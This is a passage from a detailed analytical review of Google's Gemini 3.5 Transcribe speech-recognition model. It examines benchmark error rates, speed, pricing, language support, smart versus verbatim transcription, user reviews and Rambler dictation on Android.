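Noise also seems to make invented text more likely. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) covers Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B, two models that, like Transcribe, combine speech recognition with a language model. They rarely invented text on recordings of parliamentary speeches, but the rate reached 20% on noisier phone calls. The researchers labelled most of the cases automatically, partly by word error rate, so some of that 20% may be badly misrecognized speech rather than invented text.

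None of these studies tested Transcribe, but invented text could be harder to spot in its smart mode than in a verbatim transcript. A perfectly formed sentence may look out of place among "ums" and broken phrases, but not among sentences that have all been edited.

### What a proper test would measure

A proper test would start with recordings of people speaking naturally. Soon after each recording, the tester would ask the speaker what they meant and turn the answer into a checklist, much as Gosai and colleagues did for their shopping lists. For the guest list, the speaker would say whether Alice was invited, and any transcript that gave the right names would pass, however it was worded.

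The tester would then count each type of failure separately, because a single average would hide which failures are serious. Leaving in an "um" is untidy, but omitting a guest or adding the wrong "a.m." or "p.m." can mislead people. The test should also include fluent sentences that resemble corrections. "There's actually no Wednesday meeting" contains the words "actually no Wednesday", as Google's example does, but the speaker isn't correcting anything, so the model should leave the sentence unchanged.

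Running every recording through both modes would help identify the cause of a failure. If the verbatim transcript has "Alice" and the edited one doesn't, the model probably recognized the name and removed it. If the name is missing from both, the model probably failed to recognize it.

### Why edited text has no speaker labels or word timings

Google gives no reason for limiting speaker labels and word timings to verbatim mode. Timings are probably limited because an edited transcript, unlike a verbatim one, can contain words that don't correspond to a moment in the recording. The speaker never said "PM", and the "1." at the top of the list stands for two spoken words.

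Speaker labels are less obviously incompatible, since a model could in principle edit each person's words separately. But the edits could be wrong if the model mixes up the speakers. If one colleague says "Let's meet on Tuesday" and another replies "actually no, Wednesday", a model that treated this as one person's correction would write "Let's meet on Wednesday" and omit the disagreement. Google has published no example of smart transcription with two speakers, so it is unclear how the model handles such exchanges.

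The live version is slightly more flexible because only "word annotations" are unavailable in smart mode, according to Google's guide. A program could probably still use each utterance's timings to find the right few seconds of audio, but not the exact word.

These limits matter most for records that someone may later have to check, such as a witness interview or a medical consultation. Hesitations can be evidence in these records. Teleki and colleagues note that an "um" can signal that the speaker is uncertain, and smart transcription is designed to remove it. The edited text also has no word timings to help a reader who doubts a sentence find it in the recording.

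An organisation that wants both a readable transcript and one it can check against the audio has to transcribe each recording twice, once with smart transcription and once in verbatim mode with speaker labels and timings. It should also keep the audio, because even a verbatim transcript can contain words that nobody said.

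## Accuracy and speed in English benchmark tests

Google's two headline error rates, 2.6% for recordings and 4.0% for live speech, come from an English test that Artificial Analysis runs on dozens of transcription services. The firm sends each service the same audio, about eight hours in total. An outside test that includes rivals is better evidence than a company's own measurements, but this one covers only the kinds of speech in those eight hours.

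### The recordings in the test

The audio comes from three sets:

| Set | Kind of speech | Recordings | Total length | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-AgentTalk | Scripted requests, read aloud | 469 | 250 minutes | 50% |
| VoxPopuli | Speeches in the European Parliament | 628 | 119 minutes | 25% |
| Earnings22 | Companies' calls with investors | 6 | 115 minutes | 25% |

Each set's weight is close to its share of the total audio length, so a minute of audio counts about the same in all three. But each earnings call makes up about 4% of the score, as much as 39 of the short scripted clips, so one call with a bad phone line could noticeably change a model's result.

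Artificial Analysis made the AA-AgentTalk set itself, to imitate what people say to voice agents, programs that answer phone calls or carry out spoken requests. In one clip a caller asks for a payment plan, and in another someone adjusts the lights in a dining room. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), the firm recruited people from 17 accent groups to read prompts aloud on their own devices, most often a laptop with its built-in microphone. For a quarter of the recordings, they had to speak in a particular way, such as quickly, quietly or slightly out of breath. About 30% of the recordings have background noise. The firm reviewed around 1,300 recordings, kept 469 and checked every transcript by hand.

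Artificial Analysis keeps this set private, so models are unlikely to have trained on it. The other half of the score comes from parliamentary speeches and earnings calls, which are public.

The firm's corrections to the reference transcripts of the two public sets lowered models' error rates by an average of 3.5 percentage points on the parliamentary speeches and 5.6 points on the earnings calls. Comparing Google's 2.6% with a score from the uncorrected transcripts would therefore be misleading.

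### How the scoring treats "um", numbers and spelling

Artificial Analysis cleans up both the reference transcript and the model's output before scoring. This step, called normalisation, can greatly change the result. In the firm's example, a speaker says "Hello, I'm Dr. Smith. I have twenty-five patients today." and a model returns "hello i am doctor smith i have 25 patients today".

Most readers would call that transcript correct but untidy. A program that compared the raw text would count eight errors in nine words, an error rate of 89%, because "Hello," differs from "hello", "Dr." from "doctor" and so on. After normalisation, the two texts are identical and the error rate is zero.

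The current rules, from May 2026, also accept different ways of writing codes and names. For example, "CLM-2024-0873" matches "CLM 2024 0873", and "Mateo" matches "Matteo". Differences that change the meaning still count as errors, so a model should lose a mark for leaving out the dollar sign in "$50".

The 2.6% figure doesn't measure whether Google's verbatim mode keeps "um" and "uh", because normalisation deletes them. Artificial Analysis kept spoken repetitions such as "the the" in its references, so a model that writes "the" once gets a deletion error. It removed broken-off words, such as the "evac-" in "evac- evacuate", because there is no single right way to write them. A model that includes the fragment could therefore be penalised even though the speaker said it.

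### Combining three results into one

The overall score is a weighted average:

overall error rate = 0.5 × AA-AgentTalk + 0.25 × VoxPopuli + 0.25 × Earnings22

Scribe v2, a model from the speech company ElevenLabs, led the ranking in February 2026 with error rates of 1.6%, 1.8% and 4.1% on the three sets. Its overall score, which counts the first set for half and the other two for a quarter each, was 2.3%.

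Two models with the same overall score can have different strengths. Here are two invented examples that both come to 2.6%:

| | AA-AgentTalk | VoxPopuli | Earnings22 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0% | 1.8% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| Model B | 1.2% | 2.8% | 5.2% | 2.6% |

Model B would be the better choice for a company building a phone agent, and Model A for one transcribing investor calls. Google's launch post gives only the overall figure for Transcribe.

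### Rank, speed and price for recordings

Twelve systems had lower error rates than Gemini 3.5 Transcribe on 24 November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. They ranged from 1.7% to 2.5%. These are some of them, with Google's two models and OpenAI's for comparison:

| System | Company | Word error rate | Speed factor | Price per 1,000 minutes |
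|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview | Alibaba | 1.7% | 20.0 | $2.82 |
| Scribe v3 | ElevenLabs | 1.9% | 55.9 | $3.33 |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | Microsoft | 2.0% | 341.6 | $1.67 |
| Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 | SpaceXAI | 2.3% | 160.6 | $1.67 |
| AssemblyAI-STT-3.7 | AssemblyAI | 2.5% | 108.6 | $3.50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | Google | 2.6% | 102.5 | $5.00 |
| GPT Transcribe | OpenAI | 3.3% | 63.6 | $4.50 |
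| Chirp 3 | Google | 4.3% | 30.7 | $16.00 |

The speed factor is the length of a recording divided by the time the service takes to return the text. At a factor of 102.5, the service transcribes an hour of audio in about 35 seconds. The factor includes network delays and varies from week to week (it was 88.1 for Transcribe in late October), so small differences mean little.

Google's model fell quickly in Artificial Analysis' speech-to-text rankings because other companies released better models, while its own error rate stayed at 2.6%. *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Review* (Paramkusham, 2026) reported that it was fifth at launch. The Chinese version of the leaderboard, *语音转文本 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, showed it in ninth place by 27 October. The Japanese version, *音声文字起こしAIモデル・プロバイダーランキング*, showed it in eleventh place on 17 November and thirteenth a week later.

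I would treat AssemblyAI's and Google's models as equally accurate. At 150 words a minute, the test contains roughly 73,000 words, so the 0.1-point gap between them is about 70 mistakes in eight hours of speech. Alibaba's model has a clearer lead, with an error rate of 1.7%, or about a third fewer mistakes than Google's.

The Microsoft, SpaceXAI and AssemblyAI models in the table are all more accurate, faster and cheaper than Transcribe, although AssemblyAI's lead in accuracy and speed is slight. For clear English recordings, a new customer would need some other reason to choose Google, such as a feature or language that the others lack.

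For an existing Chirp 3 customer, the new model is a big improvement. The relative fall in errors is

(4.3 − 2.6) ÷ 4.3 = 0.40, or about 40%

In a 1,000-word transcript, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe makes about 26 mistakes instead of 43. It is also more than three times as fast and costs 69% less.

### Where the $5 comes from

Google charges for the recording model by the token, so Artificial Analysis has to measure how many tokens typical audio uses. Vercel, which resells access to AI models, lists the rates as $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Paramkusham reports that Google estimates the cost at about $0.003 a minute for the audio and $0.002 for the text. The total is about $5 per 1,000 minutes, the same as Artificial Analysis' figure.

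A fast speaker costs slightly more than a slow one, because the same minute of audio produces more text.

Google DeepMind's model card doesn't give the number of tokens in a second of audio, but the price suggests about 25. At $2 per million tokens, the $0.003 charged for a minute of audio buys 1,500 tokens. An hour would then use about 90,000 tokens, just under the model's input limit of 96,000. This is only an estimate because the prices are rounded, but it fits the one-hour limit in the Gemini API.

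### Comparison with Google's general-purpose models

Some of Google's general-purpose Gemini models can also transcribe recordings nearly as accurately as Transcribe. In February 2026, before Transcribe was released, Gemini 3 Pro came second in the Artificial Analysis test with an error rate of 2.9%. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* noted that Google hadn't trained it specifically for transcription.

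Transcribe builds on Gemini 3 Pro and scored 2.6%, compared with 2.9% for the older model. Some or all of that difference may come from Artificial Analysis's scoring rules, which were relaxed after Gemini 3 Pro was scored, rather than from Google's extra training. Between February and November, the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Scribe v2 fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points, probably because of the rule change. If Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by as much, it would now be between 2.6% and 2.8%, and Transcribe would be only slightly more accurate, or no more accurate.

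The gains in speed and price are much clearer. These are the November figures for some of the general-purpose models that Google still offers:

| Model | Word error rate | Speed factor | Price per 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 2.6% | 102.5 | $5.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high setting | 2.8% | 9.1 | $18.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high setting | 2.9% | 20.0 | $4.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, minimal setting | 3.4% | 92.3 | $1.10 |
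| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low setting | 3.6% | 49.0 | $7.72 |

The settings control how much a model reasons before it answers. At the high setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matches Transcribe's accuracy but takes more than six minutes to transcribe an hour of audio and costs over three times as much.

Flash-Lite makes about eight more mistakes per 1,000 words than Transcribe but costs roughly a fifth as much, or $1,100 instead of $5,000 for a million minutes of audio. The savings may be worth the extra mistakes if people only need to search the transcripts, but may not be if they will publish them.

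### Live accuracy

Google's 4.0% error rate for live speech was behind the leaders even before launch. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-WER Streaming* (2026), published in June, ranked Cartesia's Ink-2 first at 3.59% and ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime second at 3.64%. Google's model makes about four more mistakes per 1,000 words than Ink-2, a difference few people would notice in captions. The ranking for recordings has changed a lot since August, and Google's rivals in live transcription have probably improved too.

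The live test uses the same audio as the test for recordings. Google's live model made about 54% more mistakes than its recording model, which may be partly because it has less context, but the way the audio is split may also matter. Artificial Analysis usually cuts the earnings calls into pieces of about 30 seconds for live models, but sends whole calls to recording models that can handle them. Google's live sessions last at most 10 minutes and the shortest call lasts about 14 minutes, so no single session could have covered a whole call. The live model's 4.0% error rate therefore doesn't measure how it copes with a long session, and it isn't evidence against the stalls a developer reported on Google's forum.

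### What Google's 70% refers to

Google's claim of a 70% improvement over Chirp 3 refers to the time to final transcript. Artificial Analysis measures this by playing audio to the service at normal speed. When a separate program, Silero VAD, detects that the person has stopped speaking, the tester signals the service to finalise the text. The timer runs from that signal until the next final transcript arrives. Services that can't accept such a signal get up to two seconds to produce a final transcript on their own. If they don't, the tester takes an interim one.

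Google's live model accepts an end-of-speech signal from the developer's software, so Artificial Analysis probably tested it this way. If so, the measured time excludes the wait for silence before the signal, which is part of the delay users experience.

Google's post doesn't give the times in seconds. If Chirp 3 took 1 second and Transcribe takes 0.3 seconds, that is a 70% reduction. With a program that also waits for half a second of silence, the user's delay would fall from 1.5 seconds to 0.8, a smaller but still worthwhile reduction of 47%.

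The 70% reduction in latency from Chirp 3 also does not show how Transcribe compares with other companies' models. In June, Ink-2 and Scribe v2 Realtime took between 0.09 and 0.21 seconds. Transcribe would take 0.21 seconds or less only if Chirp 3 took 0.7 seconds or less. Google advertises "sub-second latency" for the live model, which is too imprecise for a comparison.

Speed is also easy to gain by sacrificing accuracy. The fastest model in June, Deepgram's Flux, returned its final text in 0.02 seconds but had an error rate of 7.36%, about twice that of the leaders. It could be a sensible choice for a voice agent that only has to recognise "yes" or "no", but probably not for captions.

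Vercel's *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live* lists Google's live model at $0.54 per hour of audio, which is $9 per 1,000 minutes. That is 80% more than Google charges for recordings. The live services in the June test cost between $2 and $17 per 1,000 minutes. Scribe v2 Realtime, at $6.50, and one version of Ink-2, at $4, were both cheaper and slightly more accurate than Google's model.

### A separate test for speaker labels

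A transcript can have every word right and still attribute a sentence to the wrong person. By mid-November, Artificial Analysis had added a test of speaker labelling, with 97 English conversations between two and eight people. The services don't know in advance how many people are talking. The score is the word diarization error rate:

WDER = (words given to the wrong speaker + words given to nobody) ÷ words scored

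If a conversation has 200 scored words, and a model attributes 12 to the wrong speaker and misses 4, its error rate is 16 ÷ 200, or 8%.

The overall result is a plain average of three error rates, for conversations with two people, three or four people, and five to eight people. A model with rates of 2%, 8% and 20% would score 10%, which is too high for phone calls and too low for large meetings. The separate rates matter even more than usual for Transcribe because Google calls its speaker labelling for larger groups experimental.

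Artificial Analysis publishes these results as charts, separately from the main table of error rates, speeds and prices. Google's launch figures don't cover speaker labels, so the 2.6% doesn't show how well the model tells speakers apart.

### Higher error rates in Superwhisper's test

Superwhisper, which sells a dictation app, found an average error rate of 8.2% for the recording model, about three times the Artificial Analysis figure. Its *Speech to text benchmarks* ranks the company's own model first with 6.6%, so the ranking deserves some suspicion. However, Superwhisper publishes the results for each set of recordings, including those where competing models did better.

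Superwhisper ran Google's model on 27 August, the day after launch, with these results:

| Set | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| LibriSpeech Other (audiobooks) | 4.0% |
| Common Voice, Australian English | 4.6% |
| Phonetic vocabulary | 6.2% |
| Loquacious (mixed sources) | 6.8% |
| Earnings 22 | 8.8% |
| Common Voice, spontaneous English | 9.1% |
| AMI Meetings | 10.7% |
| Earnings 22, with custom vocabulary | 15.8% |

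The 8.2% is a simple average of the eight rows, so the earnings calls count twice. Without the custom vocabulary row, the average would be 7.2%.

A comparison of several models shows that the high figures aren't peculiar to Google's:

| Model | Artificial Analysis | Superwhisper | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe v2 | 2.2% | 7.5% | 5.3 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 2.6% | 8.2% | 5.6 points |
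| GPT Transcribe | 3.3% | 7.8% | 4.5 points |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 5.2% | 10.1% | 4.9 points |

All four do about five points worse, so the test is probably the main cause. Mistakes in the reference transcripts are one likely reason. Artificial Analysis found so many in a version of the AMI meetings that it dropped the set, and correcting the earnings call transcripts lowered error rates on them by an average of 5.6 points. If Superwhisper used the original transcripts and Google's model benefited equally from the corrections, its error rate on earnings calls would fall from 8.8% to 3.2%. No model scored that low on Artificial Analysis' earnings calls in February, so the real benefit may be smaller, but mistakes in the references could still explain most of the gap on this set.

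Harder audio is another likely reason. Superwhisper's test includes real meetings and unscripted speech, while half of the Artificial Analysis score comes from recordings of people reading aloud. The two testers may also normalise text differently. If Superwhisper's program keeps "um" and its references leave it out, each "um" in a verbatim transcript counts as an added word.

The two tests also differ on which model is more accurate, with Google's making fewer mistakes than GPT Transcribe in the Artificial Analysis test and slightly more in Superwhisper's. Superwhisper's *OpenAI GPT Transcribe* reports lower error rates for OpenAI's model on the meetings (10.0% against 10.7%), Australian English (3.4% against 4.6%) and spontaneous English (8.6% against 9.1%). Neither model is reliably more accurate, so a buyer would have to try both on their own recordings.

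Superwhisper also measured a much lower speed for Google's model, about 7 times real time compared with more than 100 in the other test, probably because its clips were short. If each request takes at least two seconds, a three-second clip can't be transcribed faster than 1.5 times real time, however fast the model is. For someone dictating a sentence, that wait matters more than how quickly the model processes an hour of audio.

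Superwhisper first gave the wait as 1.54 seconds. Its page, as updated on 3 September, gives 2.34 seconds with the same error rates. The longer wait lowered the model's combined score for accuracy and response time from 74 to 69. That puts Google's model last of six on the leaderboard, although it has the fourth-lowest error rate.

### The custom vocabulary result

On earnings calls, Google's model had an error rate of 15.8% with a custom vocabulary and 8.8% without one. A custom vocabulary should help with these calls, which are full of company names and technical terms, and Superwhisper doesn't explain the difference.

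The obvious suspect is that the model wrote listed terms when the speaker had said something else. Superwhisper's other scores make this unlikely to be the main cause. It reports a recall of 86.7%, presumably the share of spoken vocabulary terms that the model got right, and an F-score of 90.3%. If this is the usual F-score, which combines precision and recall, then

precision = (F × recall) ÷ (2 × recall − F) = (0.903 × 0.867) ÷ (1.734 − 0.903) = 0.94

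When the model wrote a listed term, it was right about 94% of the time. The other 6% can't account for the whole gap of seven mistakes per 100 words, because they would add only six even if every word in the transcript were a listed term. In a real call, most words wouldn't be on the list, so they would add fewer.

The list may have made the model worse at recognising ordinary words. Google recommends short lists, and Superwhisper's results don't show how many terms it supplied. But a list doesn't always harm accuracy this much. The "Phonetic vocabulary" row has an error rate of only 6.2%, and it probably used a list too, since it also has recall and F-scores.

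The two results may also come from different audio. Superwhisper labels the run without vocabulary "tail" and the run with it "canonical". Each label covers four of the eight sets, so they could be two batches of the same job. But if the vocabulary run used clips chosen for their difficult names, a higher error rate would not be surprising. Running the same clips with and without the list would show whether the list affects the error rate. Without that test, the 15.8% isn't good evidence that custom vocabularies reduce accuracy.

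### Noisy and spontaneous speech

In its launch post, Google cites the Artificial Analysis figures and then claims "strong performance across noisy, real-world environments". The overall score is weak evidence for this claim because noisy clips make up about 30% of a set that counts for half of the score, or roughly 15% of the total. If a model got 4% of the words wrong in those clips and a rival got 8% wrong, but they performed equally on everything else, their overall scores would differ by only 0.6 points.

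Scripted speech is also easier to transcribe, because people reading aloud don't have to search for words and rarely abandon a sentence halfway. Even the "meetings" in AA-AgentTalk are prompts that one person reads aloud without interruptions. The earnings calls include people talking over each other, but there are only six calls.

Superwhisper reported that Google's model had an error rate of 4.6% on the Australian recordings from Common Voice, where volunteers mostly read sentences aloud, and 9.1% on the spontaneous recordings. The speakers, accents and reference transcripts also differ, so unscripted speech may not account for the whole gap. Still, someone who dictates while thinking should expect more mistakes than an error rate of 2.6% suggests, and a company that wants to transcribe meetings should test the model on its own meetings first.

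## Accuracy in other languages

### Detecting the language and following a switch

If developers leave the language setting empty, the model detects the language from the audio. According to Google's developer guide, it also follows people who change language between sentences or in the middle of one. Linguists call this code-switching, and many bilingual people do it often. A good transcript of "I'll call you mañana, after the meeting" has one Spanish word, spelled correctly, in an English sentence.

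Google's guides don't explain how the model detects languages. Transcribe probably doesn't pick a language before it transcribes. A system that did would struggle with "mañana", because it would have picked English for the whole sentence. Transcribe builds on a language model, which writes one token at a time, so the next token after "I'll call you" can be Spanish and the one after that can be English again.

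Google promises slightly less for live speech. In its guide to the live version, Google says the model detects the language "across utterances", meaning from one stretch of speech to the next. Google also mentions code-switching, but not switches within a sentence. Anyone captioning bilingual speakers live may want to test such switches separately.

Google's sample results also have no field for the detected language. A call centre that wants to pass Spanish speakers to a Spanish-speaking clerk would have to identify the language from the transcript.

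A developer who knows the language of the audio can supply it as a hint, using a short code such as `sk-SK` for Slovak in Slovakia. A hint can include several languages, and one Google Cloud example lists Italian and American English for the same session. Google recommends hints for accuracy but doesn't say in its guides how much they help.

A language hint makes some languages more likely without ruling out the rest. Google describes it as a way to "bias recognition toward specific languages". For example, the Slovak and Russian words for tea, "čaj" and "чай", sound almost the same, so the model has to use the rest of the sentence and the hint to choose a spelling. With a hint for Slovak, it should nearly always choose the Latin spelling, but Google doesn't say that it can't write the Cyrillic one.

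### How many languages there are

The "over 85 languages" in Google's launch post are really locales. Google Cloud's table, in its September 2026 version, has 86 entries. English accounts for four of them, Spanish for three, and French, Portuguese, Bengali and Punjabi for two each. Counting every language once leaves 77. (That includes Aromanian, a relative of Romanian that Google lists as a kind of Bulgarian.)

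Google Cloud also gives each locale a readiness label, either "Supported" or "Experimental", and most are experimental:

| Readiness | Locales | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 29 | 23 |
| Experimental | 57 | 54 with no supported locale |
| Total | 86 | 77 |

The 23 supported languages are Catalan, Croatian, Danish, Dutch, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese, Romanian, Russian, Spanish, Swedish, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese. Most are European. Only one of the 12 South Asian languages in the table, Hindi, is supported, and all the African languages are experimental.

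The experimental group includes widely spoken languages such as Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Swahili. Google lists Arabic only in its Egyptian form. Tamil and Urdu, which each have tens of millions of speakers, aren't in the table.

Google Cloud lists the Spanish of Spain and the United States as supported, but Latin American Spanish, which far more people speak, as experimental. Google DeepMind, however, names Spanish among the major languages in which the model is "smoothly navigating regional accents and local dialects". Google Cloud's list deserves more weight for a company with customers in Mexico or Argentina.

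Google Cloud doesn't explain in the table how accurate transcription has to be for a language to count as supported. The labels were the same in the late-August version, so no language gained or lost supported status in the first weeks after the release.

Google's pages for Gemini API developers don't include these labels, so a developer wouldn't learn there that another part of Google considers Slovak experimental. The language list in the API guide has 84 entries but covers 83 locales, because Indian English appears twice under different names. The three missing locales are Australian English, Canadian French and the Spanish of Spain, although the guide uses the code for Spain, `es-ES`, as its example of a hint. Google's September model page has the same 84 entries.

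### What FLEURS measures

Google's published figures for accuracy across languages come from tests on FLEURS, a public set of recordings in 102 languages that Google researchers released in 2022. The researchers started with about 2,000 sentences from the Wikimedia Foundation's English-language news, travel and children's sites. Translators had already put these sentences into many other languages to test translation software. The researchers had native speakers of each language read its version aloud, which produced about 12 hours of speech per language.

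Speakers read sentences with the same meaning in every language, so no language has easier subject matter.

In its launch post, Google reports an average word error rate of 5.50% for the live model and 5.04% for the model for recordings, or about one mistake in every 18 and 20 words, respectively. The average covers "a set of top languages and locales", which Google doesn't name there or on the product page. Google also says the model improves on Chirp 3, but the text of the post includes no FLEURS score for Chirp 3 or any competitor, so readers can't tell how large the improvement is.

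The list of languages may be in a separate document on evaluation methods that Google DeepMind refers readers to in the model card. The list matters for any comparison with a rival, because two companies can both report a FLEURS average after testing different languages.

The live model makes about 9% more mistakes than the recording model on FLEURS, compared with 54% more in the English test by Artificial Analysis. Recording length could explain much of this difference, because each FLEURS recording is a single sentence and having the complete file gives the recording model little extra context. The FLEURS result is therefore weak evidence that live transcription would come as close on a long conversation.

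### Why a word means different things in different languages

The 5.04% and the 2.6% from the English test also don't show that the model is half as accurate in other languages, because the two tests use different recordings and scoring methods, and word length varies between languages.

Languages that build long words tend to have higher word error rates, even when a reader would find the transcripts equally good. In Finnish, for example, "in my house too" can be one word, "talossanikin". If the model misses the last syllable and writes "talossani", it loses only the "too", but the whole word counts as wrong, so the error rate is 100%. An English transcript that leaves out "too" has one error in four words, or 25%.

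Japanese raises a different problem, because its writing has no spaces between words. Suppose someone says "私は学生です" ("I am a student") and the model writes "私は学者です" ("I am a scholar"). One character is wrong. The error rate depends on what the tester counts:

| Unit counted | Units in the sentence | Wrong units | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Words, after software splits the sentence | 4 | 1 | 25% |
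| Text between spaces | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Testers often count characters for Japanese, Mandarin and Thai for this reason. Google calls its FLEURS result a word error rate but doesn't explain in the launch post how it treated languages like these. If the average combines word error rates for some languages with character error rates for others, it is neither a word error rate nor a character error rate.

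### What the average hides

An average of 5% is compatible with very poor results in some of the languages. Here is an invented example with 12 languages. If the model has an error rate of 3% in ten of them and 15% in the other two, the average is

(10 × 3% + 2 × 15%) ÷ 12 = 5%

Speakers of the first ten languages would see a mistake about every 33 words, and speakers of the other two about every seven. Google could advertise an average error rate of 5%, which neither group would experience.

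The choice of languages can matter even more than the spread among them. Suppose that the "top languages" were the 23 supported ones, that they averaged 5%, and that the 54 experimental ones averaged 20%. The average for all 77 would then be

(23 × 5% + 54 × 20%) ÷ 77 = 15.5%

The 20% is a guess, and the real figure could be much better or worse. Google could publish a score for most of the languages in its table, because FLEURS covers them, including small ones such as Kabuverdianu, the creole of Cape Verde. Until it does, the 5.04% is reasonable evidence that the model works well on clear speech in a group of major languages, but almost no evidence about how well it works in Slovak, Hausa or Nepali.

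The speech in FLEURS is also easy to transcribe, because the speakers read edited sentences aloud, one person at a time. They never switch languages mid-sentence, so the scores aren't evidence for Google's claims about code-switching. In English, Superwhisper found an error rate more than twice as high on meetings as on audiobooks, and there is no reason to expect conversation to be easier in other languages.

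The difference between read and conversational speech is larger in some languages than in English. An Egyptian who reads a FLEURS sentence aloud is reading Standard Arabic, the form used in newspapers and official documents. In everyday conversation, the same person speaks Egyptian Arabic, which has different grammar and many different words. A model could therefore transcribe Standard Arabic well but Egyptian Arabic badly.

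FLEURS has also been public for four years, so the model may have seen its recordings in training.

### A review from a Slovak user

A user's September 2026 post on Google's developer forum, *Feedback on gemini-3.5-transcribe*, describes how the model handled Slovak and Czech, two of the experimental languages. The user dictates articles, emails and podcasts, and had set the language hint to English, Slovak and Czech, which all use the Latin alphabet.

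Even so, the model wrote some words in another script, which the user took to be Cyrillic or possibly Greek. The user estimated that this happened five to eight times in a recording of about six minutes. The model also turned a Slovak word into Czech, although the user had spoken only Slovak, and it spelled some words as they sound. Many Slovak words are not spelled that way. For example, "chlieb", the word for bread, ends with a "p" sound.

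These mistakes would barely affect a word error rate. At 150 words a minute, six minutes of speech contain 900 words. If each case involved a single word, the foreign script would add

5 ÷ 900 = 0.6% to 8 ÷ 900 = 0.9%

A Slovak transcript could therefore have a respectable overall score and still contain a word every minute that its readers can't read.

The user much preferred the transcripts from a general-purpose Gemini model given written instructions to tidy the style, although that model tended either to keep every slip of the tongue or to cut so much that the result read like a summary. The user rated Chirp 3 below the new model overall, but slightly better at telling Slovak from Czech.

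The post is also a rare outside account of smart transcription in a language other than English. The user had that mode on throughout and complained that it left in needless repetitions and often mishandled spoken corrections. The general-purpose model sometimes got corrections wrong too. The user suggested a setting from 1 to 5 for how heavily the model edits, which would help anyone who wants only the "ums" removed.

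### How much one review can prove

If the user set up the language hint correctly, the one case in the review shows that a hint doesn't always keep other scripts out of the transcript. This fits Google's description of the hint as a bias.

The post can't show how often the problem occurs in Slovak. It has no transcripts, no count of the other mistakes, and no recordings, which a neutral tester would have posted. The figure of five to eight is one person's estimate, based on one voice. The angry tone ("truly garbage") and the offer to help Google improve the model for payment suggest the user may not be neutral, though they don't make the account false.

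The comparison with the general-purpose model is even weaker, because the user had spent time adjusting that model's instructions and doesn't report running both models on the same recording. The user also never tried verbatim mode, so the foreign letters could come from either the recognition or the editing. The user suspected that Transcribe isn't a large language model, but Google says it built Transcribe on Gemini 3 Pro. The phonetic spelling doesn't disprove this, since a large language model trained on too little Slovak could make the same mistakes.

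The complaints are more believable because Google DeepMind warns in the model card that the related speech translator can have trouble with "similar languages" and rapid switches. It gives no such warning for Transcribe. Slovak and Czech are so similar that their speakers usually understand each other.

Users of older Gemini live models have described similar faults. In *Input transcription in gemini live api is very weird*, a developer reports that the model often transcribed clear English speech in Hindi characters, even after being told to transcribe in English. In *Why is Gemini API Transcribing English into Other Languages?*, a user got "extremely random" text after telling the model that both people spoke only Slovenian. Those were conversational models that produced transcripts as a by-product, so the reports show that Google has had this kind of problem before, but not that Transcribe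 has it.

Google has not replied under the Slovak review. Developers can catch the worst of the problem with a program that searches Slovak transcripts for Cyrillic or Greek letters and resends that part of the audio. Czech words are harder to catch because they are also written in the Latin alphabet. Milk, for example, is "mlieko" in Slovak and "mléko" in Czech, so catching the error would take a Slovak dictionary or someone who reads Slovak.

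## Dictation in Google's products and the plan for Chrome

Google wrote in its launch post that Rambler and the voice input in the Gemini app for Mac already used Gemini 3.5 Transcribe for dictation.

### Rambler on Android

To use Rambler, a person taps the microphone icon on the keyboard, talks, and taps a checkmark to finish. The edited text then appears in whatever app is open. Li (2026), in *Pixel 11's Gboard Rambler is prompt-based, rather than real-time*, reported that no words appear until the user taps the checkmark. Before that, the user sees only a moving waveform in the strip where Gboard normally suggests words.

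No text appears until the user taps the checkmark, so a correction made after a long pause, which can come too late in live transcription, may still take effect. But the user also can't spot a misheard name or a microphone that has stopped working until then.

After tapping the microphone again, the user can change the text by voice, asking for a shorter version, a different tone, another word or an emoji. Gadget Hacks' *Gboard Rambler Voice Typing Upgrade Explained* pointed out before the release that Gboard already had tools for correcting dictated text after it appeared. Rambler also cleans up the text before it appears and lets the user give instructions in ordinary language.

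Rambler can use a Gboard user's personal dictionary, if they have one, for unusual names. Android Authority's *Gboard's Rambler could learn your slang as you speak along* (2026) reports that a test version of the keyboard had a second list, a "Rambler Dictionary" of words learned from the user's dictation. It seems to serve the same purpose as the custom vocabulary that developers supply, except that the user doesn't have to write it.

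Rambler normally sends speech to Google's servers. Google limits how much each person can use Rambler but hasn't published the limit. A Google representative told Android Authority that Rambler switches to its offline mode when a user reaches the limit (*Gboard Rambler has a usage limit*, 2026). It also switches when the internet connection is poor.

The offline mode is effectively the voice typing of earlier Pixel phones. It adds punctuation and capital letters and does some basic "cleanup", but it can't rewrite the style or make complicated spoken edits. Android Authority presumed that it also leaves in filler words, although "cleanup" could cover some of them. Either way, a heavy user could get noticeably worse text later in the day without changing anything.

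### Two reviews of Rambler

Colin Hughes, a former BBC producer who campaigns for accessible technology, depends heavily on voice input and bought a Pixel 11 Pro largely for Rambler. His Aestumanda article *Rambler is the reason I bought a Pixel 11 Pro*, written after a week of use, calls it the best mobile dictation he has used. Most of the WhatsApp messages he dictated to each of his parents every morning and evening came out nearly perfect, although he was usually wearing a ventilation mask while he spoke.

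Hughes also found a use that Google's launch post doesn't mention. He has a Polish carer, so he dictates a message in English, taps the microphone again and says "Make that Polish". Rambler then replaces the English text with a translation.

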